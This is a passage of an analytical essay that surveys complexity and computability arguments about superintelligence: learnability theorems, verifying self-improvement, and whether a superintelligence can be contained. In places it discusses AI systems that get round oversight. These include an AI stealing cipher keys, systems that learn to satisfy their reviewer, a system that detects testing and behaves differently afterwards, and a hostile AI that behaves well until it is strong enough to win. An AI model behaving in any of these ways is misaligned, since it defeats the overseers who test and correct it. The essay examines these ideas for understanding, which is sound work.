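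Longer keys protect only against known methods, however. The number field sieve reduced a task of 10^125 divisions to one that people have completed, and nobody has proved that a much better method can't exist. Aaronson noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's October results, and reported that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their newest models can break important ciphers. Longer keys also don't protect messages that were encrypted with a 1,024-bit key and recorded years ago.

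Adams wants to use such problems to confine AI systems, and a 2,048-bit key is a strong barrier by that standard. But Gwern points out that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, inserted weaknesses into software, and obtained keys through legal orders or by hacking. An AI that wanted to read a message protected by a 2,048-bit key would probably try to steal the key before trying to factor the number.

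## Arguments that a mind cannot be learned from data

Even if some feasible program would match a human mind, finding it might be infeasible. Today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training on examples. If such training is intractable for anything as rich as human behaviour, better hardware won't take present methods to superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith objected that past data are a poor guide to a changing world. A different argument assumes the learner has perfect data and concludes that the computation is still infeasible.

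### The AI-by-Learning problem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed version of this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They accept that thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but they argue that Dr Ingenia can't feasibly find it.

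The engineer collects examples of what people do in different situations. The formal problem, called AI-by-Learning, has these parts.

- A situation, s, is a string of n binary digits that encodes everything relevant. A behaviour, b, is a string of m binary digits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- D is the probability distribution that generates the pairs (s, b). The engineer can draw samples from it.
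- K is the size of the largest program that fits in the engineer's memory.

The task is to find a program A, no larger than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that score. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

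This standard is very low. Suppose n is 1,000 and each situation has two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n, the method need only succeed once in 1,000 tries, and the program it then produces need only be right 50.1% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume error-free data and allow any learning method, present or future. Real engineers have messier data and higher standards, so the group considers the real task even harder.

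### The proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem's input is a size limit k and a way to draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is 0 or 1. The input is guaranteed to fall into one of two cases.

- Perfect: some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of size at most k, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

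The problem is to decide which case holds. If n is 1,000 and c is 1/2, the best program in the "chance" case beats a coin toss by at most one part in three billion. The two cases are still hard to tell apart, because the program that predicts perfectly in the "perfect" case is hidden among roughly 2^k candidates. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
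2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on samples from the instance. It returns a program A.
4. Test A on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best score.
6. In the "perfect" case a good program exists, so at least one run of M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. In the "chance" case M has no such program to find. So answer "perfect" if the best score is noticeably above 50%, and "chance" otherwise.
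7. The number of runs and tests is polynomial, so this is a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. If no such algorithm exists, then neither does M.

With the figures above, 5,000 runs give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Testing each program on 25 million fresh samples measures its score to within about 0.01 percentage points, enough to tell 50.1% from 50%.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which seem human-like in loose tests but fail strict ones. They extend this conclusion to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. In a press release on ScienceBlog, van Rooij called human-level AI "impossible" and its pursuit "a fool's errand".

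### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 2. This reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The method M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance instance can come from any process that generates them efficiently, and nobody has shown that they resemble anything people do. M might learn well from human behaviour and fail on those samples, in which case there is no contradiction.

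The proof does work if M has to succeed on every distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But then the theorem only shows that no feasible method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute. Researchers already knew this, and their standard example is a rule that depends on a secret cipher key.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would establish too much, because nothing in it depends on the behaviour being human. It would apply equally to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and so imply that learning to label them is intractable, yet a neural network had learned to do this well by 2012. A simpler counterexample is the task of telling whether an image's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above or below 128. A learner that considers only brightness cut-offs has one number to estimate. If it sees 1,000 typical examples and puts the cut-off midway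 between the nearest ones on either side, it will misjudge about one new image in 2,000.

The mistake is like calling a particular SAT problem hard because SAT is NP-complete. SAT is easy when every condition mentions at most two switches. For example, "switch 4 or switch 9 is on" means that if 4 is off, 9 must be on, so a program can set one switch and work out which others that forces.

Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one in data quality and required accuracy, but they also made it harder, because the method must cope with distributions that no human would produce. Contrary to what they thought, they therefore did not establish a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

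### Attempts to repair the proof

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that the distribution isn't wholly arbitrary, since some process must be able to generate it in polynomial time. This requirement excludes very little, because it allows data in which people speak in random strings or break the rules of chess at every move.

Another way to repair the argument would be to find a part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, and without the key their output looks random. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written steps, the rule may become much easier to learn. If the data leave them out, the problem is artificial, because nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random pad. A learning system can also handle such cases without breaking the encryption. Lance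 Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* argues that machine-learning models manage complexity by using probability. For an encrypted message, a model can give every possible digit the same probability, and nobody without the key could do better.

The theorem's low bar is another problem for this repair. The formula averages over all situations, so a system can fail completely in some of them and still pass. If 1% of situations involve secret ciphers, a system that fails at all of those but acts like a person in half of the others scores 49.5%, while random guessing scores almost nothing when the possible behaviours are long strings. A repaired proof would therefore have to show that nearly all human behaviour is unlearnable.

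The theorem's low standard also makes it possible to test van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it. Suppose that a behaviour is a reply of 100 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 10^143 such strings, and even if a trillion trillion of them were acceptable, random typing would produce one with a probability of about 10^-119. A chatbot that gave an acceptable reply once in a thousand tries would do vastly better than that, and current chatbots succeed far more often than once in a thousand.

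Strictly, the requirement is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no test at a fixed size can refute it. But people also deal only with situations of limited size, and for the same reason the theorem proves nothing definite about those situations.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a better point when they say that AI systems make errors no person would make, and that loose tests miss these errors. But, as Rapaport argued against Landgrebe and Smith, a machine doesn't have to copy a mind to match it. Even if someone proved that machines can't learn to imitate people, machines might still outperform people by other means, such as practising against themselves.

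Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He doesn't claim that machines can learn a human-like mind, and he allows that people may never find a design suited to learning one. He concludes that a valid proof of infeasibility would need an exact mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for the assumptions that designers build into learning systems.

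Van Rooij's group doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but it has kept to its conclusion. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest again called AI systems decoys and cited the 2024 paper.

Informal predictions about what machines can't learn have a mixed record too. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller found that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-2's larger successor, GPT-3, succeeded the same year, which counted against their argument. He adds that GPT-3's success may show only that scaling hadn't yet reached its limits.

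### What built-in assumptions do to the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Chollet used against the idea of general intelligence, can also seem to rule out a general learner. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a yes or a no to each of the eight possible settings of three switches. There are 2^8 = 256 such rules. A learner sees the answers for six settings. Four rules fit those answers, one for each way of answering the other two. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, the four are equally likely now, so any guess about an unseen setting has a 50% chance of being right, however clever the learner or fast the computer.

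Now suppose the learner assumes that the answer is always the same as one particular switch or always its opposite, which leaves six rules. The learner sees a yes for on-off-off, for on-on-off and for on-on-on. Only "same as the first switch" fits all three examples, so they determine the other five answers. If the assumption is false, the learner will probably be wrong about some of those five. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias.

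Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from these theorems that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies which tasks matter and how often they occur. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a universal learner, but it doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines. Majumdar points out that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and that people routinely fail at arithmetic that is trivial for a computer.

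So the question is whether designers can find assumptions that suit the world we live in, as they have for photographs. A detector that examines every pixel of a one-megapixel image has a million adjustable numbers, or weights. A convolutional network instead slides small detectors across the image, and a detector that is five pixels by five, for example, has 25 weights. This builds in the assumption that an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. The assumption is true of photographs, though it would be useless for encrypted images.

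Nobody has proved that similarly good assumptions exist for everything a mind does. But as Guerzhoy argues, whether learning from experience works depends on what our universe happens to be like, so a theorem about the average over all possible worlds can't settle it.

### The hardness of training a tiny network

The other older result is about computation. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training even a very small neural network can be NP-complete. Their network has three threshold units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two of the units read n binary inputs, and the third combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the correct output for every example in a given list.

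With 100 switches, this network has only 205 adjustable numbers, yet companies routinely train networks with billions. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about finding a perfect fit to the worst possible list of examples with a network of fixed size. Fitting the examples is easy if the network can grow. For 1,000 different examples, the network can have one unit for each example whose answer is yes. That unit has a weight of +1 for each switch that is on in its example and −1 for each that is off, and its threshold is the number of switches that are on in the example. The unit then outputs 1 only for that exact example. A final unit outputs 1 if any of the others does. A computer can write down this network immediately, and it fits every example.

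Such a network only memorises the list, so it would be useless on new cases, but it does show that the hardness in Blum and Rivest's theorem comes from allowing only two units. Engineers rarely need the smallest network that fits the data, and they can tolerate some errors.

They also changed the units. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect and gives a training program no indication of which direction is an improvement. Smoother units solve this, but in a network with many layers the signal that guides training can shrink at every layer. If each of 20 layers halves it, only about a millionth is left. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) attributes much of the later success to units that pass a positive signal through at full strength, and to better choices of starting weights. It says these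 changes mitigated the old barriers without eliminating them.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar infer from Blum and Rivest that even if some setting of a network's weights would give it a skill, that is no general reason to expect training to find that setting. This is a sound reply to the argument that a network large enough to represent a human mind will therefore learn to be one. But it isn't evidence that training will fail, and training has succeeded at many skills that people once thought out of reach, such as labelling photographs.

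### The brain as an existence proof

Evolution used limited resources to produce human minds. The Ingenia theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution didn't have, so van Rooij and colleagues could reply that brains are no counterexample. But they would then be conceding that a feasible process can produce minds, and engineers could look for another such process.

A sceptic who denies that any feasible process can produce a mind must accept, as Guerzhoy described, either that P equals NP or that evolution was exponentially lucky. Accepting P = NP would commit the sceptic to the existence of an algorithm that, as Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, makes it trivial to break the best encryption, optimise global shipping routes and automate mathematical proof. It would also defeat the sceptic's argument about learning, because it would remove the hardness that the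 Ingenia theorem relies on.

The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that the time needed to find the most intelligent program of a given length grows exponentially with that length. One reason it gives is that general intelligence would be a "magic wand" for solving every problem, and such things tend to be mathematically impossible. It also cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that tries every program as an explanation of the data. Even when limited to programs that run for at most T steps, this method takes about T × 2^T steps. For T = 100, that is about four million years at 10^18 steps a second.

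The post uses observer selection to explain how evolution could have produced minds even if designing one is very hard. Suppose that minds evolve on only one suitable planet in 10^100. An infinite universe would still contain infinitely many planets with minds, and anyone who wonders how minds arose must live on one of them. The fact that minds evolved on Earth would then be no evidence that this was likely.

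The post tests this idea against the timing of the step. If a very unlikely step happened by luck, it was about equally likely to happen at any time while conditions allowed it. The post places the step after our ancestors became chimp-like. It takes hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago, as the most recent simpler development the step might have depended on. It ends the window when Earth's trees die out, which it expects in about 600 million years. On these figures the window is about 700 million years long and the step came within the first 100 million, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. So the timing doesn't rule out luck, but it isn't evidence for luck either.

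Observer selection also removes evidence without supplying any, because it is consistent with minds being either easy or nearly impossible to produce. The sceptic still needs independent reasons to think they are hard to produce. The post's author called the magic-wand argument "rather vague" and conceded to a commenter that human-level AI might be feasible with available resources even if the problem grows exponentially. A later note described the treatment of observer selection as "unforgivably oversimplified".

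Observer selection can also explain only what observers needed in order to exist. Crows and octopuses solve novel problems, and their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago. We would exist even if they were stupid, so their abilities suggest that evolution can reach a moderate level of intelligence without extraordinary luck. They don't show the same for the last step to human intelligence, which seems to have happened only once. A commenter on the post thought even this step might have happened earlier, since chimpanzees show self-awareness and some problem-solving.

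The post's distinction between people and machines has not held up well. Its author said that the argument didn't apply to narrow AI, and that humans were distinguished by their ability to find patterns that can be expressed in language or logic, such as every number in a sequence being prime. Current AI systems routinely find such patterns, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If there is a hard component that only luck can supply, it seems that either these abilities don't require it or the systems acquired it from people.

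The possibility that evolution was lucky also doesn't make people safe. The post suggests that somebody could reverse-engineer the brain, keep the hard component that evolution stumbled on, and improve the rest. It expects an authoritarian government to try this first, and warns that the result could be a worldwide dictatorship. Training on human writing may be an easier way to copy that component, because what people write is a product of whatever evolution found. A sceptic who relies on luck therefore also needs an argument that machines can't acquire a mind's abilities from the record of human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem doesn't provide one.

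## Arguments that no one can verify a more intelligent machine

An AI that rewrites its own program needs a way to tell which changes make it better, and its builders want to know whether it is safe. Rice's theorem seems to rule out both checks, because it shows that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Some sceptics infer that an AI can't reliably improve itself, and people who fear superintelligence infer that nobody can make sure it is harmless. Both arguments use nearly the same proof, so a good reply to one usually answers the other.

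### Ranking minds by what they can compute

One sceptical argument from computability starts from the fact that some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and doesn't involve checking. Even a machine that was given the answer to every question of the form "does this program halt on this input?" couldn't always answer "is there any input on which this program runs forever?" The second problem is one level higher in an endless hierarchy of increasingly hard problems.

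The next step is to place minds on the ladder by treating a mind, together with its tools and descendants, as an infinite sequence of finite machines, each of which keeps some of its predecessor's memory. Such sequences can provably solve problems that no Turing machine can, and they occupy infinitely many rungs, each more powerful than the last. Human intelligence supposedly lies no higher than the second rung. The resources needed to solve some problems on that rung grow faster than any computable function, so, the argument goes, exponentially faster computers will not get us to superintelligence.

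Only the claims about the sequences are theorems, and the claim about the human level is a conjecture. The sequences get their extra power from how they are defined. An infinite sequence needn't follow any rule, so the nth machine could have the answer to the nth halting question written into it, even if no one could ever find that answer. The ladder also has rungs above the human level, so it is no evidence of a ceiling.

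The ladder is a poor measure of intelligence. All ordinary programs sit at the bottom, so a beginner's chess program ranks the same as AlphaGo Zero. As Yampolskiy replied to Walsh, a machine also needn't solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent.

### Checking whether a change is an improvement

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each one. An ideal checker would always give an answer, and would accept every improvement and nothing else. To show that no such checker can exist, they use a simple score, which is 1 if a program prints 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it prints anything else or runs forever.

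1. Suppose that somebody has written an ideal checker, V. Given the texts of an old program and a new one, it accepts the new one exactly when it has the higher score.
2. Let the old program, p, always print 0. Its score is 0.
3. Write a new program, q, that runs V on the texts of p and q. This means that q has to use its own text, which a classic theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows any program to do.
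4. If V accepts q, then q prints 0. If V rejects q, then q prints 1.
5. Suppose that V accepts q. Then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so V has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
6. Suppose that V rejects q. Then q scores 1, so V has rejected a genuine improvement.
7. V is wrong either way, so no ideal checker exists.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Rice's theorem implies that the ideal checker is impossible. The construction goes further by producing a specific program that defeats a given checker, because the program scores low if the checker accepts it and high if the checker rejects it. Developers often see a milder version of this problem, in which a system learns to produce what its reviewer rewards instead of good work.

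Moser and colleagues also tried weakening the requirements. A checker that tosses coins, and is right at least two times in three on every case, can't exist either, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. Asking the checker only to pick one genuine improvement from a list that contains some doesn't help. If the checker is kept secret, the AI may not be able to write the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

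These arguments exempt human reviewers because humans aren't programs. However, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system can. If that includes brains, no human reviewer could be an ideal checker either.

The guarantees return if the checker considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most T steps. It can then try them all and pick the first that beats the old program's score within the time limit. This procedure always finishes, and it is never wrong about the score it measures. A candidate that uses the self-referential trick now scores nothing, because to run the checker it must run other candidates for up to T steps each, which exceeds its own limit.

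Even with this checker, a program's measured score can rise while its ability falls. Suppose that a program can solve ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0 out of 10. Each change makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another of the slow ones. After five changes, its measured score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

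Other designs, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. If the rules of proof are sound, such a checker never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. In the example above, proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one will never print 1, and some programs run forever without anybody being able to prove it. The checker could still find infinitely many other improvements.

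Developers of real self-improving systems mostly do without proofs and have turned to statistical tests and benchmarks, according to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and uses benchmarks to check whether the new version is better. Zhang and colleagues also report that such loops tend to stop improving eventually, sometimes after only a few rounds, and that language models are bad at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. This is a real problem for self-improvement, but it is caused by poor feedback rather than undecidability.

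So the theorem doesn't prove the sceptics' case, and Moser and colleagues write that their results "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur". An AI can improve itself without accepting every good change and rejecting every bad one. Suppose that half of all proposed changes make it 1% better, half make it 1% worse, and its checker is wrong 40% of the time. Of every 1,000 changes it accepts, about 600 are good and 400 are bad. Since 1.01^600 × 0.99^400 is about 7, it ends up about seven times better. Undecidability has no bearing on whether useful changes keep coming at that rate.

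Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no test can certify general intelligence, and concludes that any self-improvement scheme that relies on an AI certifying its own generality is "ill-posed". The proof is doubtful because it covers only agents with fixed limits on time and memory, while the standard proof of Rice's theorem needs programs that may run for any length of time before they act. A digital agent with a fixed time limit can read only so many symbols, so it has a finite number of possible behaviours. A large enough table could list which of them count as general, though perhaps nobody would know how to fill it in. Even if Majumdar's theorem holds, an AI can get better at its work without certifying that it is generally intelligent, a possibility Majumdar accepts.

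### Checking whether a program will do harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict harm, and the paper proves that no general method can do this.

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans.
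2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, which harms nobody because T has no contact with the outside world. If T ever finishes, the new program does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. So anyone could solve the halting problem by asking Harm about the new program. Since Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

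"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and concludes that containing it is impossible. The paper also infers from Rice's theorem that we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. The Max Planck Society's press release had the headline "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines".

The headline claim is much stronger than the theorem. The program in step 2 would be easy to contain if a guard could recognise the harmful action when the program attempts it. The guard could let T run for any length of time and block the last step, without needing to know whether T halts. The problem is undecidable because Alfonseca and colleagues require the strategy to predict harm in advance. In practice, the difficulty is recognising harmful actions. An email to a laboratory might be an ordinary order or a step towards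 a weapon, and a guard less intelligent than the sender may not be able to tell. This is a serious problem, but it isn't caused by the halting problem.

Limiting the time a machine takes for each action doesn't make the problem decidable. A language model, for example, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so it always produces the next word. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) covers machines that respond within a fixed time but may operate forever, and its proof applies to properties such as always following the rules of ethics. A robot could stand idle, which we suppose is ethical, while it simulates some Turing machine a few steps at a time, and start to break the rules if the simulation ever finishes. This robot is always ethical exactly when the Turing machine never halts, so no program can decide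 from a robot's code, for every robot, whether it will always be ethical. Watching a robot behave ethically for any finite time doesn't show that it always will.

### What remains hard in finite settings

Real computers have finite memory and run for a finite time, so in principle every question about a particular computer is decidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that this helps less than one might hope.

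Exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed system is safe in one fixed finite environment. But in the worst case this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Researchers believe such problems can be harder than NP-complete ones. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the difficulty with chess, which has about 10^44 possible positions. Examining them all at 10^18 positions a second would take about three billion billion years. Deciding whether a system is safe in every possible finite environment is again undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

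The paper also considers systems that modify themselves. If a rule for self-modification sometimes turns a safe system into an unsafe one, no program can decide for every system whether its next modification will keep it safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem excludes only a method that works for every system. Particular systems can still have proofs. Suppose that safety means always printing a non-negative number. A program that prints 1, then replaces itself with one that prints 2, then one that prints 3, and so on, changes its behaviour at every step but is obviously safe forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the kinds of modification a system can make would avoid the theorem, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

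Two of the paper's other points matter more in practice. Checking takes time, so a company that runs a modified system before the check has finished is using a system nobody has verified. The company can avoid this by waiting, but waiting has a commercial cost. A system can also pass every test in a finite set and misbehave on the first case outside it. If the tests grow each year, a system could change each year so that it passes all the current tests but still fails on cases just beyond them.

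Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But some checkers can be far simpler than the systems they check. For example, a program that only checks steps of logic confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. This works because "the proof is correct" has an exact meaning, while nobody has an equally exact statement of "this plan will do no harm".

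### Why the theorems leave room for verification

These results are all about every program, or every system of some broad kind. As Fox points out in a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anybody from deciding whether a particular program has a property. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to verify, even if its language also allows programs that nobody can verify. The proofs don't imply that the first superintelligence will be one of the difficult cases.

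Fox also notes that Rice's theorem covers only what a program does, not how its code is written. A program can check, for example, whether another program's code contains an instruction to open a network connection. Designers can therefore restrict themselves to machines they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this can't work for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to deal with the whole state of the world and formal verification covers only restricted programs and inputs. This is a good reason to expect verification to be difficult and expensive, and companies currently can't prove much about the systems they train. But their conclusion that it can't work is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

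People also rely on testing where they have no proof. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and that we are right to be confident it won't. They think it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and say computability theory can't answer this. Gumbau Mezquita similarly says that whether a particular system will ever fail is an empirical matter.

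The same replies apply to the sceptical argument that undecidability prevents an AI from improving itself. An AI can verify particular changes, restrict itself to kinds of change that it can check, and test the rest. Anyone who dismisses the theorem about harm because we can test programs has to accept that an AI can also improve itself by testing. Similarly, people who think undecidability makes a superintelligence uncontrollable can't dismiss the sceptical argument as irrelevant to practice. Both arguments need a further reason why testing isn't enough.

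### Whether testing is enough

For safety, the further reason is that some errors can't be undone. The AI in the earlier example became seven times better even though its checker was wrong 40% of the time, because the gains outweighed the losses. Gains can't make up for an irreversible disaster. If each change had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an undetected and irreversible disaster, 1,000 changes would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

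Testing can't easily show that the chance of failure per change is low enough. A system that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so passing them all is good evidence that it fails less often than that. Equally strong evidence that it fails less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion tests. The tests would also have to resemble the situations in which people use the system, and a system that can tell when it is being tested could pass them all and behave differently afterwards.

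People worried about superintelligence have explained why testing could be good enough for self-improvement but not for safety. Bostrom argued in his book that an AI with hostile goals would have reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on those goals only once it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in theirs that nobody can test a superintelligence under the conditions that matter most, because a failure there would leave no one to learn from it. These arguments depend on disputable premises about what an AI would want and be able to do, and computability theory supports none of those premises.

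Sceptics who argue from undecidability haven't given an equivalent reason for self-improvement. If a change makes an AI worse, someone can usually restore the previous version and try something else. The drift that Moser and colleagues describe could waste a lot of effort, but a more thorough test would expose it.

Sceptics could try to use the argument about safety themselves. An AI that cares about its goals would face the same problem with its successor as we face with it, since a successor with different goals might be impossible to stop. A cautious AI might therefore decline to build one. Moser and colleagues cite research, some of it by Yudkowsky, on how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself. But a cautious AI could still make changes that leave its goals alone, such as running the same program faster. At present, companies rather than AI systems also decide whether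 to build the next model, and they don't wait for a proof. A sceptic who expects an AI to hold back for this reason has also accepted that failing to verify a more intelligent machine is dangerous.

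## Arguments that self-improvement runs out

An AI that tests its own changes may still find that good changes become scarcer. Some sceptics accept that machines will help design better machines, but expect each round of improvement to be smaller than the last, so that the process fades before it gets far. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which people have tried to estimate from simple formulas, the history of research and, in 2026, an AI company's internal data.

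### Naam's model

Naam thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. His example is an "N²" problem, in which creating a mind of ability N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only about 40% better than itself, and that successor could design one only 19% better again. The gains would keep shrinking, and all of them together would only double the first AI's ability.

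The arithmetic works as follows, if ability means ability to do AI research and the original team has an ability of 1.

1. The team builds an AI of ability 2. This takes 2² = 4 units of work, which the team does in, say, a year.
2. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so it does 8 units in a year. That is enough for a mind of ability √8, or 2.83, which is 41% better than 2.
3. The new mind does 4 × 2.83 = 11.3 units in a year. That is enough for an ability of 3.36, a gain of 19%.
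4. Later minds reach 3.67, then 3.83, and approach 4. A mind of ability 4 does 16 units in a year, just enough to build another mind of ability 4.

The gains, as multipliers, are 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, each the square root of the one before. If a mind of ability N takes N^k units of work instead, each multiplier is the previous one raised to the power 1/k. The gains after the initial doubling together multiply ability by 2^(1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + …), which equals 2^(1/(k−1)).

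| k | Next three gains after the initial doubling | Total further gain | Final ability (original team = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26%, 8%, 3% | 1.4 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 41%, 19%, 9% | 2 times | 4 |
| 1.5 | 59%, 36%, 23% | 4 times | 8 |
| 1.1 | 88%, 77%, 68% | about 1,000 times | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 100%, 100%, 100% | no limit | no limit |

Naam concluded from a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows in proportion, or almost in proportion, to the intelligence. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power k, any k above 1 does produce a ceiling. But when k is 1.1, the ceiling is about 2,000 times the ability of the original team, which most people would call a takeoff.

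The conclusion therefore depends on k, which nobody has measured for designing minds. Naam chose k = 2 by analogy with chemistry, where the computation needed by the fastest approximate methods grows as N². In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam allowed that the difficulty might rise exponentially. If designing a mind of ability N takes e^N units of work, self-improvement in the same calculation stops at about 3.1 times the team's ability, not far below the 4 times that N² allows. The limit changes much more between k = 2 and k = 1.1.

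### What the model holds fixed

Naam's model also gives every generation the same amount of time. With k = 2, an AI of ability 4 can't improve on itself in a year, but in four years it does 64 units of work, enough for a mind of ability 8. The next doubling takes eight years. If each generation can take as long as it needs, ability keeps growing linearly with no ceiling, though slowly and never explosively.

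Naam's curves also assume fixed computing power, which was Gwern's main complaint. Suppose instead that the AI gets twice as much computing power in each generation and uses it to run copies of itself. With k = 2, two copies of an AI of ability 2 do 16 units of work in a year and build a mind of ability 4. Four copies of that mind do 64 units in the next year and build a mind of ability 8, so ability doubles every year. This is optimistic, because copies that work in parallel partly repeat one another's work. Naam conceded in a follow-up post that the curves leave out new hardware and general improvements in chips, although he meant them to include any hardware the AI designs for itself.

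In an earlier version of his post, Naam described an AI twice as intelligent as its makers that could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (An ability of √2 is about 70% of an ability of 2.) Gwern replied that this makes no sense, since the AI could easily copy itself and get 100%. In Naam's revised version the AI does improve on itself, so that objection no longer applies.

The rest of Gwern's reply still holds. Naam had written that shrinking gains fall short of "escape velocity". Gwern pointed out that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had claimed that growth must go on forever, so what matters is where it stops. Gwern also compared people with cats. A person has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million, and although each added neuron probably brought a smaller gain than the one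 before, people still came to dominate the planet.

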